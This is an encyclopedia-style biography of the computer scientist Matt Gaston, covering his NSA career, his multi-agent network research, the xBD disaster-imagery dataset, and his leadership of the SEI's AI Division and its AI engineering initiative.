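# Matt Gaston's Career, from the National Security Agency to the SEI's AI Division

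## Education, the National Security Agency and later posts

Matt Gaston is an American computer scientist who directs the AI Division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense. The division helps the department develop and use artificial intelligence. Gaston also helps lead the National AI Engineering Initiative, a programme to make building AI systems an established engineering discipline. Before joining the SEI in 2011, he spent about ten years at the National Security Agency (NSA), some of them as an Air Force officer, and held a research post at the defence contractor General Dynamics.

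His job matters to military AI mainly because the SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which the government pays for and Carnegie Mellon University runs. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) dates its charter to 1984, and it began operating early the next year. Its original task was to bring engineering discipline to the way the military made and bought software. *Renewed Mission*, Carnegie Mellon's announcement that the Defense Department had extended its contract to run the institute, describes the SEI as the only FFRDC in the country that concentrates on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity. The university told its staff and students that the five-year extension took effect on 1 July 2025 and has a ceiling of $1.5 billion. The institute may not receive the full amount, but the ceiling would allow up to $300 million a year, compared with a total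 of nearly $3 billion over the previous two decades and more. The SEI is one of the places the department can ask whether an AI system is fit to use, and Gaston runs the part of the institute that works on that question.

The NSA is the US agency that handles signals intelligence (the interception of foreign communications) and protects the government's own communications. It belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that do intelligence work. According to GovConWire's *Clandestine NSA’s Research Director Wants to Talk to GovCons* (2024), the agency's research arm is the largest research and development unit in the intelligence community, and even the agency's budget is secret. Accounts of former NSA employees, including Gaston, therefore have to rely on job titles and dates.

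| Years | Study or post |
|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | Bachelor's degree in mathematics, University of Notre Dame |
| 1998–2002 | Air Force officer and senior operations research analyst, NSA |
| 1999–2005 | Master's degree (2002) and doctorate (2005) in computer science, University of Maryland Baltimore County |
| 2002 to about 2008 | Technical leader, Advanced Analysis Laboratory, NSA |
| About 2008 to 2011 | Director of research, Viz, General Dynamics C4 Systems |
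| 2011 onwards | Software Engineering Institute; director of its AI Division since 2021 |

### Student and analyst, 1998–2005

The opening pages of Gaston's doctoral dissertation, *Organizational Learning and Network Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), give the fullest account of his early career, listing his degrees, publications and jobs with their years. He entered Notre Dame in 1994 and graduated in 1998. Later biographies give his degree as mathematics, but on his own page at the University of Maryland Baltimore County (UMBC), Gaston called it "Mathematics with Computing", which makes his later move to computer science look less abrupt.

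Gaston went to the NSA in 1998, the year he graduated, and until 2002 was a "Senior Operations Research Analyst (Officer, USAF)" in the agency's Office of Modeling and Simulation. His Air Force service, which the short biographies mention as if it were separate, therefore took place inside the NSA. Operations research uses mathematical models to make decisions such as how to route traffic through a network or divide a limited supply among competing users. A 2002 article by Gaston, Norm Curet and Jason DeVinney belongs to the same field. It presents a fast way to find every minimum-cost set of links whose removal would cut one point of a network off from another. Whether the agency used the method is unknown.

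In 2002 he became "Technical Leader" in the NSA's Advanced Analysis Laboratory, and he still held that post when he finished the dissertation in December 2005. The entry no longer describes him as an officer, so he probably left the Air Force in 2002 and stayed at the agency as a civilian, though he did not say so explicitly.

Gaston did all of his graduate study while working in these jobs. He started at UMBC in 1999, took a master's degree in 2002 and went straight on to the doctorate. His adviser was Marie desJardins, then an assistant professor, whose laboratory worked on planning and learning in multi-agent systems (sets of software agents that act on their own and must coordinate to get tasks done). His dissertation is about how such agents can improve their joint results by changing which other agents they are connected to. He also taught. His UMBC page lists a course in discrete structures,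 the basic mathematics of computer science, for autumn 2004, and gives his title as adjunct assistant professor.

In the acknowledgments he thanked "my current employer for financial support". He did not name the employer, but the NSA is the only one that fits his own list of positions, so the agency paid for at least some of the doctorate. The amount is not public, nor is the form of the support, which could have been tuition, salary or time off. The support does not show that the NSA chose the subject, since employers often pay for degrees without setting the topic. The applications Gaston developed in the dissertation, supply chains and wireless sensor networks, are not obviously intelligence problems.

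### When he left the NSA

The Software Engineering Institute's official biography, *Matt Gaston, Ph.D*, credits him with "serving in the United States Air Force, ten years at the National Security Agency", and then with advisory and research posts. The dates rule out what most readers will take this to mean, that he finished his military service and then spent a decade at the agency. He became technical leader there in 2002 and joined the SEI in 2011, which is only nine years, and he spent part of that time in industry at General Dynamics.

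So the ten years must include at least part of his time as an Air Force officer. If they include all of it, which is the simplest assumption, they run from mid-1998 to mid-2008 and leave about three years for industry. But "ten years" is a round number, and a departure in 2007 or 2009 would fit it nearly as well.

One outside source helps date Gaston's departure from the NSA. According to the SEI, while Gaston was at General Dynamics he sat on an advisory board for a research project at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The project ran from fiscal year 2008 to fiscal year 2010 (October 2007 to September 2010), according to its final report, *Network Discovery, Characterization, and Prediction* (Kegelmeyer, 2010). Gaston must therefore have been in industry for some part of those three years. That is consistent with a departure around 2008 but does not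 prove it, because he could have left the NSA in 2006 or early 2010 and still have served on the board.

### General Dynamics and Sandia

Gaston went from the NSA to Viz, where he was director of research. Viz began as MAYA Viz, a private Pittsburgh company of about 55 people that made software for people to view and work on data together. General Dynamics bought it on 1 April 2005 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *General Dynamics acquires MAYA Viz Ltd*, 2005) and put it into C4 Systems, a communications and command business in Arizona with more than 9,000 employees.

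The company's main military product was Command Post of the Future, which it had developed for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The system gave commanders and their staffs a shared picture of a situation and tools for planning and rehearsing operations together. Two US Army divisions were using it heavily in Iraq when General Dynamics bought the company, and the Army expected to take over the programme from DARPA in 2006.

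Gaston's research covered what the SEI calls the Battle Management System Division. That division's business included Command Post of the Future. When the Army awarded General Dynamics a further two-year contract for the system, worth up to $78 million, the company's vice president of Battle Management Systems spoke for it, according to Shephard Media's *General Dynamics wins US Army CPOF award*. Some of Gaston's research probably touched the product, but his biographies name no project from these years, so any role he had in it is a guess.

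Gaston's place on the Sandia board is easier to connect with what he knew. The laboratory funded the project, the Networks Grand Challenge, from money it sets aside for research of its own choosing. Philip Kegelmeyer, who led it, described the aim as developing and testing ways to analyse "adversarial networks". This meant finding patterns in large sets of data about who or what is linked to whom, for use in cybersecurity and against the spread of weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *2009 Newsnotes* (2009) briefly describes the second meeting of the External Advisory Board, where the team presented its progress to a chosen group of academics, industrial scientists and members of the intelligence community. Gaston had a recent doctorate on networks, a job in industry and a decade of past work at the NSA, so he could have been chosen from any of the three groups.

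### The move to Carnegie Mellon

He joined the SEI in 2011. He may not have moved far, since Viz began in Pittsburgh, where the SEI has its headquarters, but his biographies do not include where he worked for General Dynamics. They also omit his first title at the SEI.

By November 2020 he was director of the SEI's Emerging Technology Center (ETC), the unit where its AI engineering work began. The programme for a panel he led that month, the Software Engineering Institute's *Advancing AI Engineering for Defense and National Security* (2020), describes his job as helping the Defense Department and the intelligence community (which includes his former employer, the NSA) to find, evaluate and adopt new computing technology.

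The SEI appointed Gaston to run its new AI Division in mid-2021. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), is dated 1 July, but Leishman (2021) had reported the news on 29 June in *Matthew Gaston to Head AI Division at Carnegie Mellon’s Software Engineering Institute*, for the trade site Executive Gov. Paul Nielsen, then the SEI's director and a retired Air Force major general who had himself worked at the NSA, praised Gaston's experience "from industry, the DOD, and the intelligence community".

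Gaston is also an adjunct associate professor in Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science, a part-time or secondary appointment outside the permanent faculty. In 2021 the university listed him in the Institute for Software Research, and newer biographies list him in the Software and Societal Systems Department. Both names refer to the same unit. The institute, founded in 1999, changed its name, as the university's *Christin Named Head of Software and Societal Systems Department* explains.

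He held the same positions in 2026. *Matt Gaston*, a speaker page from the Texas start-up investor Capital Factory, lists him as director of the AI Division and adjunct associate professor. *Dr. Matt Gaston*, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association of intelligence agencies and their contractors, gives the same directorship but shortens the other title to "adjunct professor".

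The management above him has been changing. Nielsen decided to step down after more than two decades, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*. On 2 November 2026, the university named Jason M. Brown the next director and chief executive, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO* (2026).

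### How reliable the biographies are

Nearly everything public about Gaston's career comes from Gaston himself or from an organisation with a reason to present him well. It may still be accurate, and the sources do not conflict on the main facts (his degrees, his employers and the year he joined the SEI). But agreement between the biographies is weaker evidence than it seems. Capital Factory's text matches the SEI's almost word for word, so it is good evidence that he was still using those titles in 2026 but does not independently confirm anything earlier.

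The only real discrepancy is over Gaston's title in his second job at the NSA. In his 2005 dissertation, he called himself "Technical Leader" of the Advanced Analysis Laboratory. Carnegie Mellon's 2021 announcement gives his title as "technical director", which sounds more senior. Both could be right, because he stayed at the agency for some time after finishing the dissertation and may have been promoted. Someone may also have inflated or misremembered the title later. The dissertation is the better source for 2002 to 2005, since he wrote it while he held the job. For the years after 2005, the university is the only source.

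INSA's page needs the most caution. It calls Gaston "a founder of the discipline of AI Engineering", while the SEI's biography calls him "a leader" of the initiative to establish that discipline, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend. INSA also credits him with building and deploying AI systems at scale in government and industry, but names none of them. Its "decade inside" the NSA matches the SEI's ten years, and both fit the dates if his Air Force service counts towards the total. The SEI seems to count that service elsewhere in the biography, which was in use by 2026 and credits him with "over 25 years" in technology and national security. That total requires a start before about 2001, when he was still in the Air Force.

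All of these accounts omit several basic facts, including his Air Force rank and the dates he left the NSA and started at Viz. The larger gap is his work at the NSA. The names of his two offices suggest mathematical modelling and data analysis, and he published openly on networks while he worked there. Neither he nor the agency has said which problems he worked on, who used the results, or whether any of the published research came out of the job.

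## Published research on agent networks and satellite images

Nearly all the papers Gaston published while he worked at the NSA are about networks. He listed nine of them, dated 2002 to 2005, in his dissertation, and wrote seven of those with his adviser, Marie desJardins.

The two papers without her are closer in subject to his job titles. *An efficient network flow code for finding all minimum cost s–t cutsets* (2002), written with Norm Curet and Jason DeVinney, deals with the minimum-cost ways to cut one point of a network off from another. A conference paper with Lara Diamond and Miro Kraetzl reports power laws in how communication networks change. Under a power law, most values are small, but very large ones are far more common than under a bell curve. Gaston also wrote a paper with Kraetzl and W. D. Wallis on detecting change in a network from its diameter, the longest of the shortest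 routes between its points.

### The question behind the dissertation

In his doctoral work, Gaston studied how a group of software agents can organise itself when no agent can see the whole group. These agents are simple programs that follow fixed rules, not the language-model agents of the 2020s. In a large system, each agent interacts only with the few others it is linked to, and the pattern of links affects how much the group gets done.

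Gaston argued that finding the best pattern of links in advance takes too much computation for many large groups, and that where the agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody with the authority to impose it. He proposed instead that each agent choose and change its own links. He and desJardins called the result an agent-organized network.

This would not obviously work, because an agent with only local information can easily make a change that hurts the group, and two neighbours that rewire at the same time can each spoil the other's change.

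### Forming teams

In *Agent-Organized Networks for Dynamic Team Formation*, Gaston and desJardins (2005) tested the idea on a deliberately simple model. Each agent has one skill, which never changes. Tasks arrive at a fixed rate, every agent hears about them, and each task needs several skills. A team must have all of those skills, and the network must link every pair of members, either directly or through other team members.

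An idle agent starts a team for an unclaimed task with a probability equal to the share of its neighbours that are also idle, since a team is unlikely to fill up if everyone nearby is busy. If a team already includes one of its neighbours and still needs the agent's skill, the agent always joins. After that it cannot leave. If the team is still incomplete when the task expires, all the members have wasted their time.

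The measure of success for the whole group is a simple ratio:

performance = teams successfully formed ÷ tasks introduced

Each agent also keeps its own score, the fraction of the teams it has joined that were successful.

An agent rewires by dropping one link and adding another, so the total number of links stays the same and the group cannot improve simply by gaining links. An agent that rewires cannot join a team in the same step. Gaston and desJardins compared two rules for rewiring.

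Under the structure-based rule, an idle agent decides at random whether to rewire, with probability 1/N at each step in a group of N agents. It drops a random neighbour and then chooses a new one from among its neighbours' neighbours, favouring those with many links. If k is an agent's number of links, the probability of choosing candidate j is:

P(j) = k of candidate j ÷ sum of k over all candidates

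If three candidates have 6, 3 and 1 links, their chances of being chosen are 60%, 30% and 10%. This rule, which network scientists call preferential attachment, does not depend on how well any agent is doing.

The performance-based rule uses only the agents' own scores, not their number of links. A score counts once the agent has tried at least ten teams. An agent rewires when its score is below its neighbours' average. It drops the neighbour with the lowest score, asks the one with the highest for a referral, and links to that neighbour's best-scoring contact that it doesn't already know. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 0.2 of its teams and its three neighbours score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is 0.3, so the agent drops the neighbour at 0.1 and asks the one at 0.5 for a referral. If that neighbour's best other contact scores 0.6, the agent links to it. The agent then resets its own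 score to zero so that the new score reflects its new position.

The neighbour at 0.1 has now lost a link without deciding to. If that was its only link, it is permanently cut off from the group, because under both rules, agents find new partners through existing neighbours.

### What the simulations found

Gaston and desJardins ran 50 simulations, each with 100 agents and a different starting network. They scattered the agents at random over a square and linked those that were close together, which roughly imitates a field of sensors. There were ten kinds of skill. A task needing ten agents arrived every second step, stayed open for ten steps and took another ten steps to complete. This was a heavy load, since half of the agents would have been at work at any given time even if every team had formed instantly.

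The links stayed fixed for the first 2,000 steps to give a baseline. About 7,500 steps after rewiring began, the structure-based rule had nearly doubled the group's performance on average. The performance-based rule did almost as well with far fewer rewirings, which would matter wherever changing a link takes a lot of resources.

The near doubling started from a low base. In one run that the paper follows in detail, the structure-based rule raised the share of tasks that got a team from 4.2% to 6.8%. In another, the performance-based rule raised it from 7.0% to 14.2%. The two runs began with different networks, so they do not show which rule is better, but in both, more than 85% of tasks still failed to get a team at the end.

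The success of the structure-based rule was not very surprising. Earlier work by Gaston, John Simmons and desJardins had found that networks built by preferential attachment were good for forming teams, and the rule steers towards such a network. The performance-based rule doesn't aim for such a network, but it also produced short routes and a few hubs with many links. Gaston and desJardins reasoned that well-connected agents have more teams to choose from and therefore tend to score well, so agents looking for successful partners end up linking to hubs.

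### Why hubs help

A network is called scale-free when its members' numbers of links follow a power law, with a few large hubs and many sparsely linked members. This pattern appears in Gaston's 2002 paper with Diamond and Kraetzl. In *The Effect of Network Structure on Dynamic Team Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), Gaston and desJardins compared several kinds of fixed network and found that scale-free ones were the most efficient. They attributed this to "diversity support", roughly the variety of teams that a network allows.

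If 100 agents are arranged in a ring, each linked to the agents on either side, a connected team of ten must be ten agents in a row, and there are only 100 such teams. If the same agents form a star, with one hub linked to everyone else, the hub and any nine other agents can form a team, which gives about 1.7 trillion possible teams. But every team in the star needs the hub, and an agent can be on only one team at a time. A scale-free network has several hubs, so it keeps much of the variety of possible teams without sending every task through one agent.

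Glinton, Scerri and Sycara (2008) built on the 2005 work in *Agent Organized Networks Redux*. They examined the networks that rewiring produces and attributed the high performance and fast improvement to the networks' scale-free structure. They said that earlier studies had not analysed these networks, which is a little unfair to Gaston, whose dissertation tracks their diameter, their clustering and the spread in the number of links. They also went beyond his findings by showing that capping each agent's links at the number of skills in the population did not harm performance. With ten skills, an agent gains nothing from an eleventh link, so the largest hubs were wasting communication. They used this finding to design a method based on passing tokens between agents, which performed better than the earlier approach with about a tenth of the messages.

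The basic idea holds despite that result, since agents with limited knowledge can still organise themselves well. But the result is evidence against the 2005 rules as a practical design.

### How far the results carry

The benefit of rewiring depends heavily on the starting network. The clearest evidence is in a companion paper on trade, *Agent-Organized Networks for Multi-Agent Production and Exchange* (Gaston and desJardins, 2005). In it, 400 agents each produce one of two goods but want equal amounts of both, so they have to trade with their neighbours. The paper measures how unbalanced their holdings remain. Agents that are gaining too little drop the links they seldom trade over and find new partners, either by searching the whole group or through a referral from the neighbour they are dropping.

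| Starting network | Search of the whole group | Referral favouring big producers of the other good | Referral favouring well-connected agents | Random referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-like lattice | 82% | 58% | 58% | 49% |
| Square grid | 54% | 34% | 23% | 2% |
| Random links | 48% | 1% | −13% | −42% |

The figures give the reduction in imbalance compared with leaving the network alone, and a negative figure means rewiring increased the imbalance. When the network started as a ring-like lattice, where goods must pass through many agents, even random referrals cut the imbalance by half. When it started with random links, which already give short routes, the best referral rule made no measurable difference and the other two increased the imbalance. Searching the whole group always worked best, but it required examining 395 agents for each new link, compared with about three for a referral.

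Taking the referral from the dropped neighbour also ensures that the network never breaks apart, because the two agents still have a contact in common afterwards. In his dissertation, Gaston used the same method to repair the flaw in the team-formation rules, and added a simple form of learning in which each agent tracks whether rewiring has lately helped it. He tested this on 200 agents with 300 random links. With the links fixed, the agents formed teams for about 14% of tasks. The best new rule improved on that by about 55%, to roughly one task in five. Random rewiring also helped, though less, and Gaston guessed that this was because it spreads the work around.

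He also applied the approach to supply chains and to wireless sensors, which can adjust their transmission power to reach more or fewer other sensors. In simulations with 200 to 400 sensors, his method used less power on average than LINT, an existing decentralised method, and kept a similar or larger share of the sensors in one connected network. He left sensors that move or break down to future work, although adaptation ought to be most useful in those cases.

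Simulations like these are good at showing that something is possible. The skills, the flow of tasks and the number of links stayed the same throughout each run, so rewiring probably explains why performance rose after it began. But the simulations cannot predict how much a real supply chain or sensor network would gain, because the percentages depend on the chosen settings, and the trade results show that a different starting network can reverse them.

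The models also assume that the agents are honest. The performance-based rule works only if neighbours report their scores truthfully, and in the trade model agents always give perfect information about what they hold. Yet Gaston and desJardins recommended agent-organized networks particularly for systems whose agents belong to different parties. A real supplier might have reason to exaggerate its record or steer a customer away from a rival, and neither 2005 paper tests this case.

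Other researchers questioned the model itself. In *Agent-Based Sensor Coalition formation* (2008), Glinton, Scerri and Sycara called the earlier models of teams "unrealistically simple" and built a more realistic one. Merida-Campos and Willmott, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, used a different model of how agents form coalitions and found that scale-free networks had several drawbacks in it. The finding that hubs are an advantage therefore applies to one family of models and not to teamwork in general.

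### Satellite images of damaged buildings

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) presents a public collection of satellite images, also called xBD, for training AI models to recognise buildings damaged in disasters. Gaston, who was directing the SEI's Emerging Technology Center at the time, is the last of its nine authors. In computer science the head of the group is often listed last, but the paper does not record who did what, so his share in the work is unknown. The first author, Ritwik Gupta, was also at the SEI. Two others, Nirav Patel and Bryce Goodman, came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. The Defense Department paid for the research through its contract for running the SEI.

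After a disaster, emergency agencies normally send people to inspect buildings within a day or two, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. Satellite images are an alternative, but many analysts had so little time that they only sorted buildings into damaged and undamaged. Gupta and colleagues wanted data that would let a model make finer distinctions across many kinds of disaster.

They collected pairs of images taken before and after 19 disasters, including hurricanes, wildfires, earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions. Annotators outlined every building in the earlier image, then laid the outlines over the later one and graded each building as undamaged, slightly damaged (such as missing pieces of roof), badly damaged (such as a partly collapsed wall) or destroyed. Experts from NASA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the California Air National Guard checked random samples,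 found mistakes in 2–3% of the labels and corrected them.

The collection has 850,736 building annotations over 45,362 square kilometres. This figure evidently counts each building twice, once before the disaster and once after. The paper's totals for each damage level, including buildings that the annotators could not classify, add up to 425,368, exactly half as many.

About three quarters of the buildings are undamaged, so a model that always answered "no damage" would be right about 75% of the time without detecting any damage. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Their first model, meant as a starting point for a public prize competition, xView2, scored only 0.27 overall. It recognised fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage, mostly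 because it classified them as having minor damage.

### How xBD has held up

Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers still test them on xBD. Shakya, Hoier and Ahmed (2026), in *From Pixels to Semantics*, used xBD images of a tornado and a hurricane to test models that describe damage in words. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) write in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* that xBD "remains the reference benchmark" and that the best methods now score about 0.80 on a version of F1 that weights each damage level equally.

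Guo and colleagues suspected that those scores overstated how well the models assess individual buildings. Damage is clustered, so a model can score well by relying on a building's surroundings. They tested nine models on damaged buildings that stand among intact ones, and every model missed between a third and a half of them. Such buildings might be harder to recognise, so they ran a second test on seven of the models, pasting intact buildings, with their pixels unchanged, into images of badly damaged neighbourhoods. Excluding floods, the models classified 73–87% of these buildings as damaged. When the researchers removed the buildings and left only the surroundings, the models still detected damage at 56–89% of the empty spots.

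This is partly the fault of the models and partly of the data. In xBD, again excluding floods, only 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, the share was 43%. A model could therefore get an excellent score on xBD and still miss many of the damaged buildings in a town like İslahiye.

Floods are different because xBD counts water around a house as damage, so using the surroundings to judge damage is consistent with that definition. For other disasters, Guo and colleagues found a partial remedy that does not require retraining the existing model. They combined its predictions with those of two small models, one that is shown only the building and one trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. This cut false alarms caused by damaged neighbourhoods by 40–69%.

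In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) argue that results across the field are hard to compare because some researchers classify whole buildings and others classify single pixels or patches of an image. Ranking models by a single overall score makes comparison harder still. Models also still struggle with disasters and regions that were not in their training data. xBD alone cannot solve these problems. Gupta and colleagues described their damage scale as a first attempt at a common standard, less precise than an inspection on the ground.

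## The Emerging Technology Center and the founding of the AI Division

Gaston joined the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in 2011 and was directing its Emerging Technology Center (ETC) by the time the institute published its review of the 2017 fiscal year, two years before xBD. The institute's later announcements do not give the year he took over the center.

The center's job was to turn new software technology into something the Defense Department and other government agencies could use. Carnegie Mellon University says that under Gaston the center's research "has grown to include" advanced computing, applied AI and machine learning, and human-machine interaction. The wording suggests that AI was not its main focus at the start.

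Several SEI projects from 2017 fall in these fields and were probably the ETC's. In one, Satya Venneti worked with two Carnegie Mellon researchers on extracting biometric data from video in real time by tracking points on a person's face. The SEI expected it to be useful in surveillance, counter-terrorism and identification. Others dealt with measuring the performance of machine-learning platforms and with building trust between people and autonomous systems, a subject the SEI returned to on a larger scale six years later.

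Most of the institute's money came from customers with a particular problem to solve. The Software Engineering Institute's *CMU SEI Collaboration* (2018) reports about $130 million a year in customer funding and about $20 million allocated by Congress. Three quarters of the congressional money went to projects of one to three years meant to produce a prototype or a proof of concept. The rest paid for one-year trials, costing $350,000 to $500,000 each, to test whether a new technology had any military use. These figures cover the whole SEI, and the ETC's share is not public. An institute funded mainly by customers will often give them its results without publishing them, which makes Gaston's years at the ETC hard to judge from outside.

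### What AI engineering means

By 2019 SEI researchers were giving advice under the name "AI engineering", and the institute held a workshop on the subject that year. In *AI Engineering* (2019), Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya set out eleven practices for officials and managers considering buying or building an AI system. The first is to make sure that the problem needs AI, because a simpler method may work better. They also recommend recording which version of the data and the model produced each result, so that a team can later explain a decision or undo a mistake, and building the system in loosely connected parts, because data and models change quickly and will need to be replaced.

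Horneman and colleagues wrote that an AI system is still software and that the established rules for building good software still apply. They also warned that teams underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times", but gave no source for the figure.

The SEI later gave a fuller definition of AI engineering in *AI Engineering* (Dzombak, 2021), a set of slides by Rachel Dzombak, then the AI Division's lead for digital transformation. The slides described a field that combines software engineering, systems engineering, computer science and human-centred design to build AI systems that meet human needs in a mission. Dzombak explained the need for this field by comparing traditional software with machine learning. In traditional software, a programmer writes explicit instructions, and an engineer can take the program apart and expect it to do the same thing each time. A machine-learning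 system learns its behaviour from data, and the result is opaque and hard to predict. For example, reading the code will not reveal that a damage-assessment model rates houses based on their neighbourhoods, so someone has to design a test that would catch it.

The SEI divides the field into three "pillars", which are the qualities it wants an AI system to have.

| Pillar | What the system must do | Main areas of work |
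|---|---|---|
| Scalable | Cope with the size, speed and complexity of a mission | Managing data and models; algorithms and infrastructure; developing and deploying AI across a large organisation |
| Robust and secure | Work reliably under uncertainty or threat | Robustness of parts and whole systems; security; test and evaluation |
| Human-centred | Work with people and for them | Understanding where and how people use the system, and noticing when that changes; teamwork between people and machines; critical oversight |

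Scalability covers small machines as well as large ones. Dzombak showed an estimate that the computing power behind the largest AI models was doubling every 3.4 months. The same slide showed the Black Hornet Nano, a military drone small enough to hold in one hand, presumably because a model that needs a data centre is no use on a device like that.

On robustness and security, she described three ways to attack a machine-learning system. An attacker can make the system learn the wrong thing, for instance by tampering with its training data so that it misreads a stop sign. An attacker can also make a well-trained system do the wrong thing by altering its input, or make it reveal private information from its training data. Ordinary software security does not fully cover any of these attacks, because the weakness is in what the model has learned.

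The human-centred pillar is the least technical. One of its tools was a checklist for teams to use alongside a set of ethical principles to look for bias and other risks and plan how to address them.

Dzombak also cited 74 incidents from a public database of AI failures, which researchers had sorted by cause. Some systems did something their designers had not intended, some became unsafe when their surroundings or inputs changed, and others went wrong because nobody could properly monitor or control them. The second cause belongs to the robust and secure pillar, while the other two are at least partly about people. None is obviously about scale, which is more about how widely an organisation can use AI than how safe it is.

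### The national initiative of 2020

The pillars were in place by 14 October 2020, when the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering for defence and national security. Gaston, then ETC director, said the initiative's goals were "scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered AI".

The money came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, rather than from the SEI's main sponsor, the Defense Department. ODNI was also to provide guidance. The announcement did not include the amount or duration of the funding. In return, the SEI promised to guide the writing of a multi-year research plan, bring in outside partners, and produce tools, practices and methods. It invited interested organisations to get in touch.

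The Software Engineering Institute presented the initiative as an answer to "a growing call for an engineering discipline for AI", and cited two advisory bodies. One of them, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Defense Department, had called for something similar when it recommended an effort to "cultivate and grow the field of AI engineering".

The other body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI, is weaker support. In its recommendations for the second quarter of 2020, the commission said it expected the joint work of ODNI and the SEI to help create a framework for testing AI. It was therefore endorsing an existing project, months before the public launch. Its reference is useful mainly for dating the initiative, which must have been under way by mid-2020.

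### The AI Division

The SEI announced the AI Division on 28 June 2021, according to Leishman's report the next day, making it about eight months newer than the initiative. Gaston has led both. The initiative is a programme with outside partners, while the division is a permanent part of the SEI.

Two days after announcing the division, the SEI published a white paper on each of the three pillars. Edwards (2021) reported for Executive Gov, in *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*, that the papers came out of the national initiative. Dzombak described them as lists of unanswered questions and areas that needed more research. In that respect they were more modest than the 2019 list, which contained instructions for managers.

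The AI Division took over the AI engineering work that the ETC had begun, along with some of its staff. Gaston moved from the ETC to the division as its director. Dzombak was still at the ETC when the white papers came out, but by October she held the same title in the AI Division. The university said that the division would "draw on" the ETC's work but did not say whether the ETC would close.

The division's stated focus was applied AI and the practical engineering questions it raises. Paul Nielsen, then the SEI's director, compared its purpose with the institute's original task in the 1980s. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he wanted to replace "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" with programmes that the Defense Department could repeat, scale up and rely on. Gaston planned to work closely with the university's AI researchers and to build a community of collaborators in government,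 industry and academia.

These aims are sensible, but neither man set a target or a date, so nobody can say exactly whether the division has met them. The Software Engineering Institute (2021) described the problem more bluntly in its notice for a webcast that Gaston and Dzombak gave in September, asking why "most AI deployments fail" and calling AI engineering a "nascent" discipline.

### Work on trust and security

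Since 2021 the SEI has started two larger efforts in AI safety and security, though neither clearly belongs to the AI Division.

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) is a joint project of the SEI and the Defense Department's research and engineering office. It began in 2023, and Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* announced it in April 2024. Trust is "calibrated" when people rely on a system as much as its abilities justify and no more. A pilot's trust is poorly calibrated, for example, if the pilot ignores a good warning system or follows a bad one.

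CaTE aims to develop standards and methods for measuring this before a system reaches soldiers. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said the centre would choose case studies and experiment with AI in real and simulated settings with a human involved. The centre was to work with every branch of the military over several years.

When Carnegie Mellon University announced the centre, it acknowledged that there were "no established standards" for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The national initiative had begun more than three years earlier, and test and evaluation had been part of the robust and secure pillar from the start. Standards take a long time to write, so their absence does not mean the initiative had failed, but one of the field's central problems was still open in 2024.

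Nielsen linked CaTE to the institute's work on AI engineering. The announcement did not name Gaston or the AI Division, so their involvement in CaTE is likely but inferred.

The link is weaker for the second undertaking, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a group that analyses and researches attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and responds to incidents. The announcement followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the SEI offered the team's help in developing the security response capabilities the order called for.

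AISIRT is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which the SEI has run since 1988. The center was the world's first computer security incident response team, and it acts as a central point for finding and correcting software flaws. Someone who discovers a flaw in an AI system can report it to AISIRT through the center's website.

AISIRT's director, Lauren McIlvenny, also works in the SEI's CERT Division, where she runs the Threat Analysis Directorate, according to *Lauren McIllvany* (the title misspells her name), a speaker page from NACD, an association of company directors. Gaston's division may well supply some of the AI expertise, because the team draws on specialists from across the university. But the evidence is too weak to count AISIRT as one of his programmes.

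The SEI has also kept trying to build the wider community that Gaston promised. In June 2023, it and a group of federal agencies hosted a two-day workshop at the National Science Foundation to inform a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in software engineering and AI engineering. Funding agencies, laboratories and companies took part, according to *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2024), a report from NITRD, the body that coordinates federal computing research.

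### Money, staff and results up to 2026

In June 2025, the Defense Department renewed the SEI's contract, securing the division's home for another five years. University president Farnam Jahanian called the renewal "a resounding vote of confidence" in his message to faculty and staff. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that it was a sole-source contract, meaning that the government did not ask anyone else to bid. The renewal shows that the department wanted to keep the SEI, but not that the SEI beat a rival, let alone that the department was pleased with the AI Division in particular.

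The SEI's announcements about the AI Division don't include its staff numbers or budget. The whole institute had 675 employees at the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The contract's $1.5 billion ceiling covers all of them, including those who work on cybersecurity and ordinary software.

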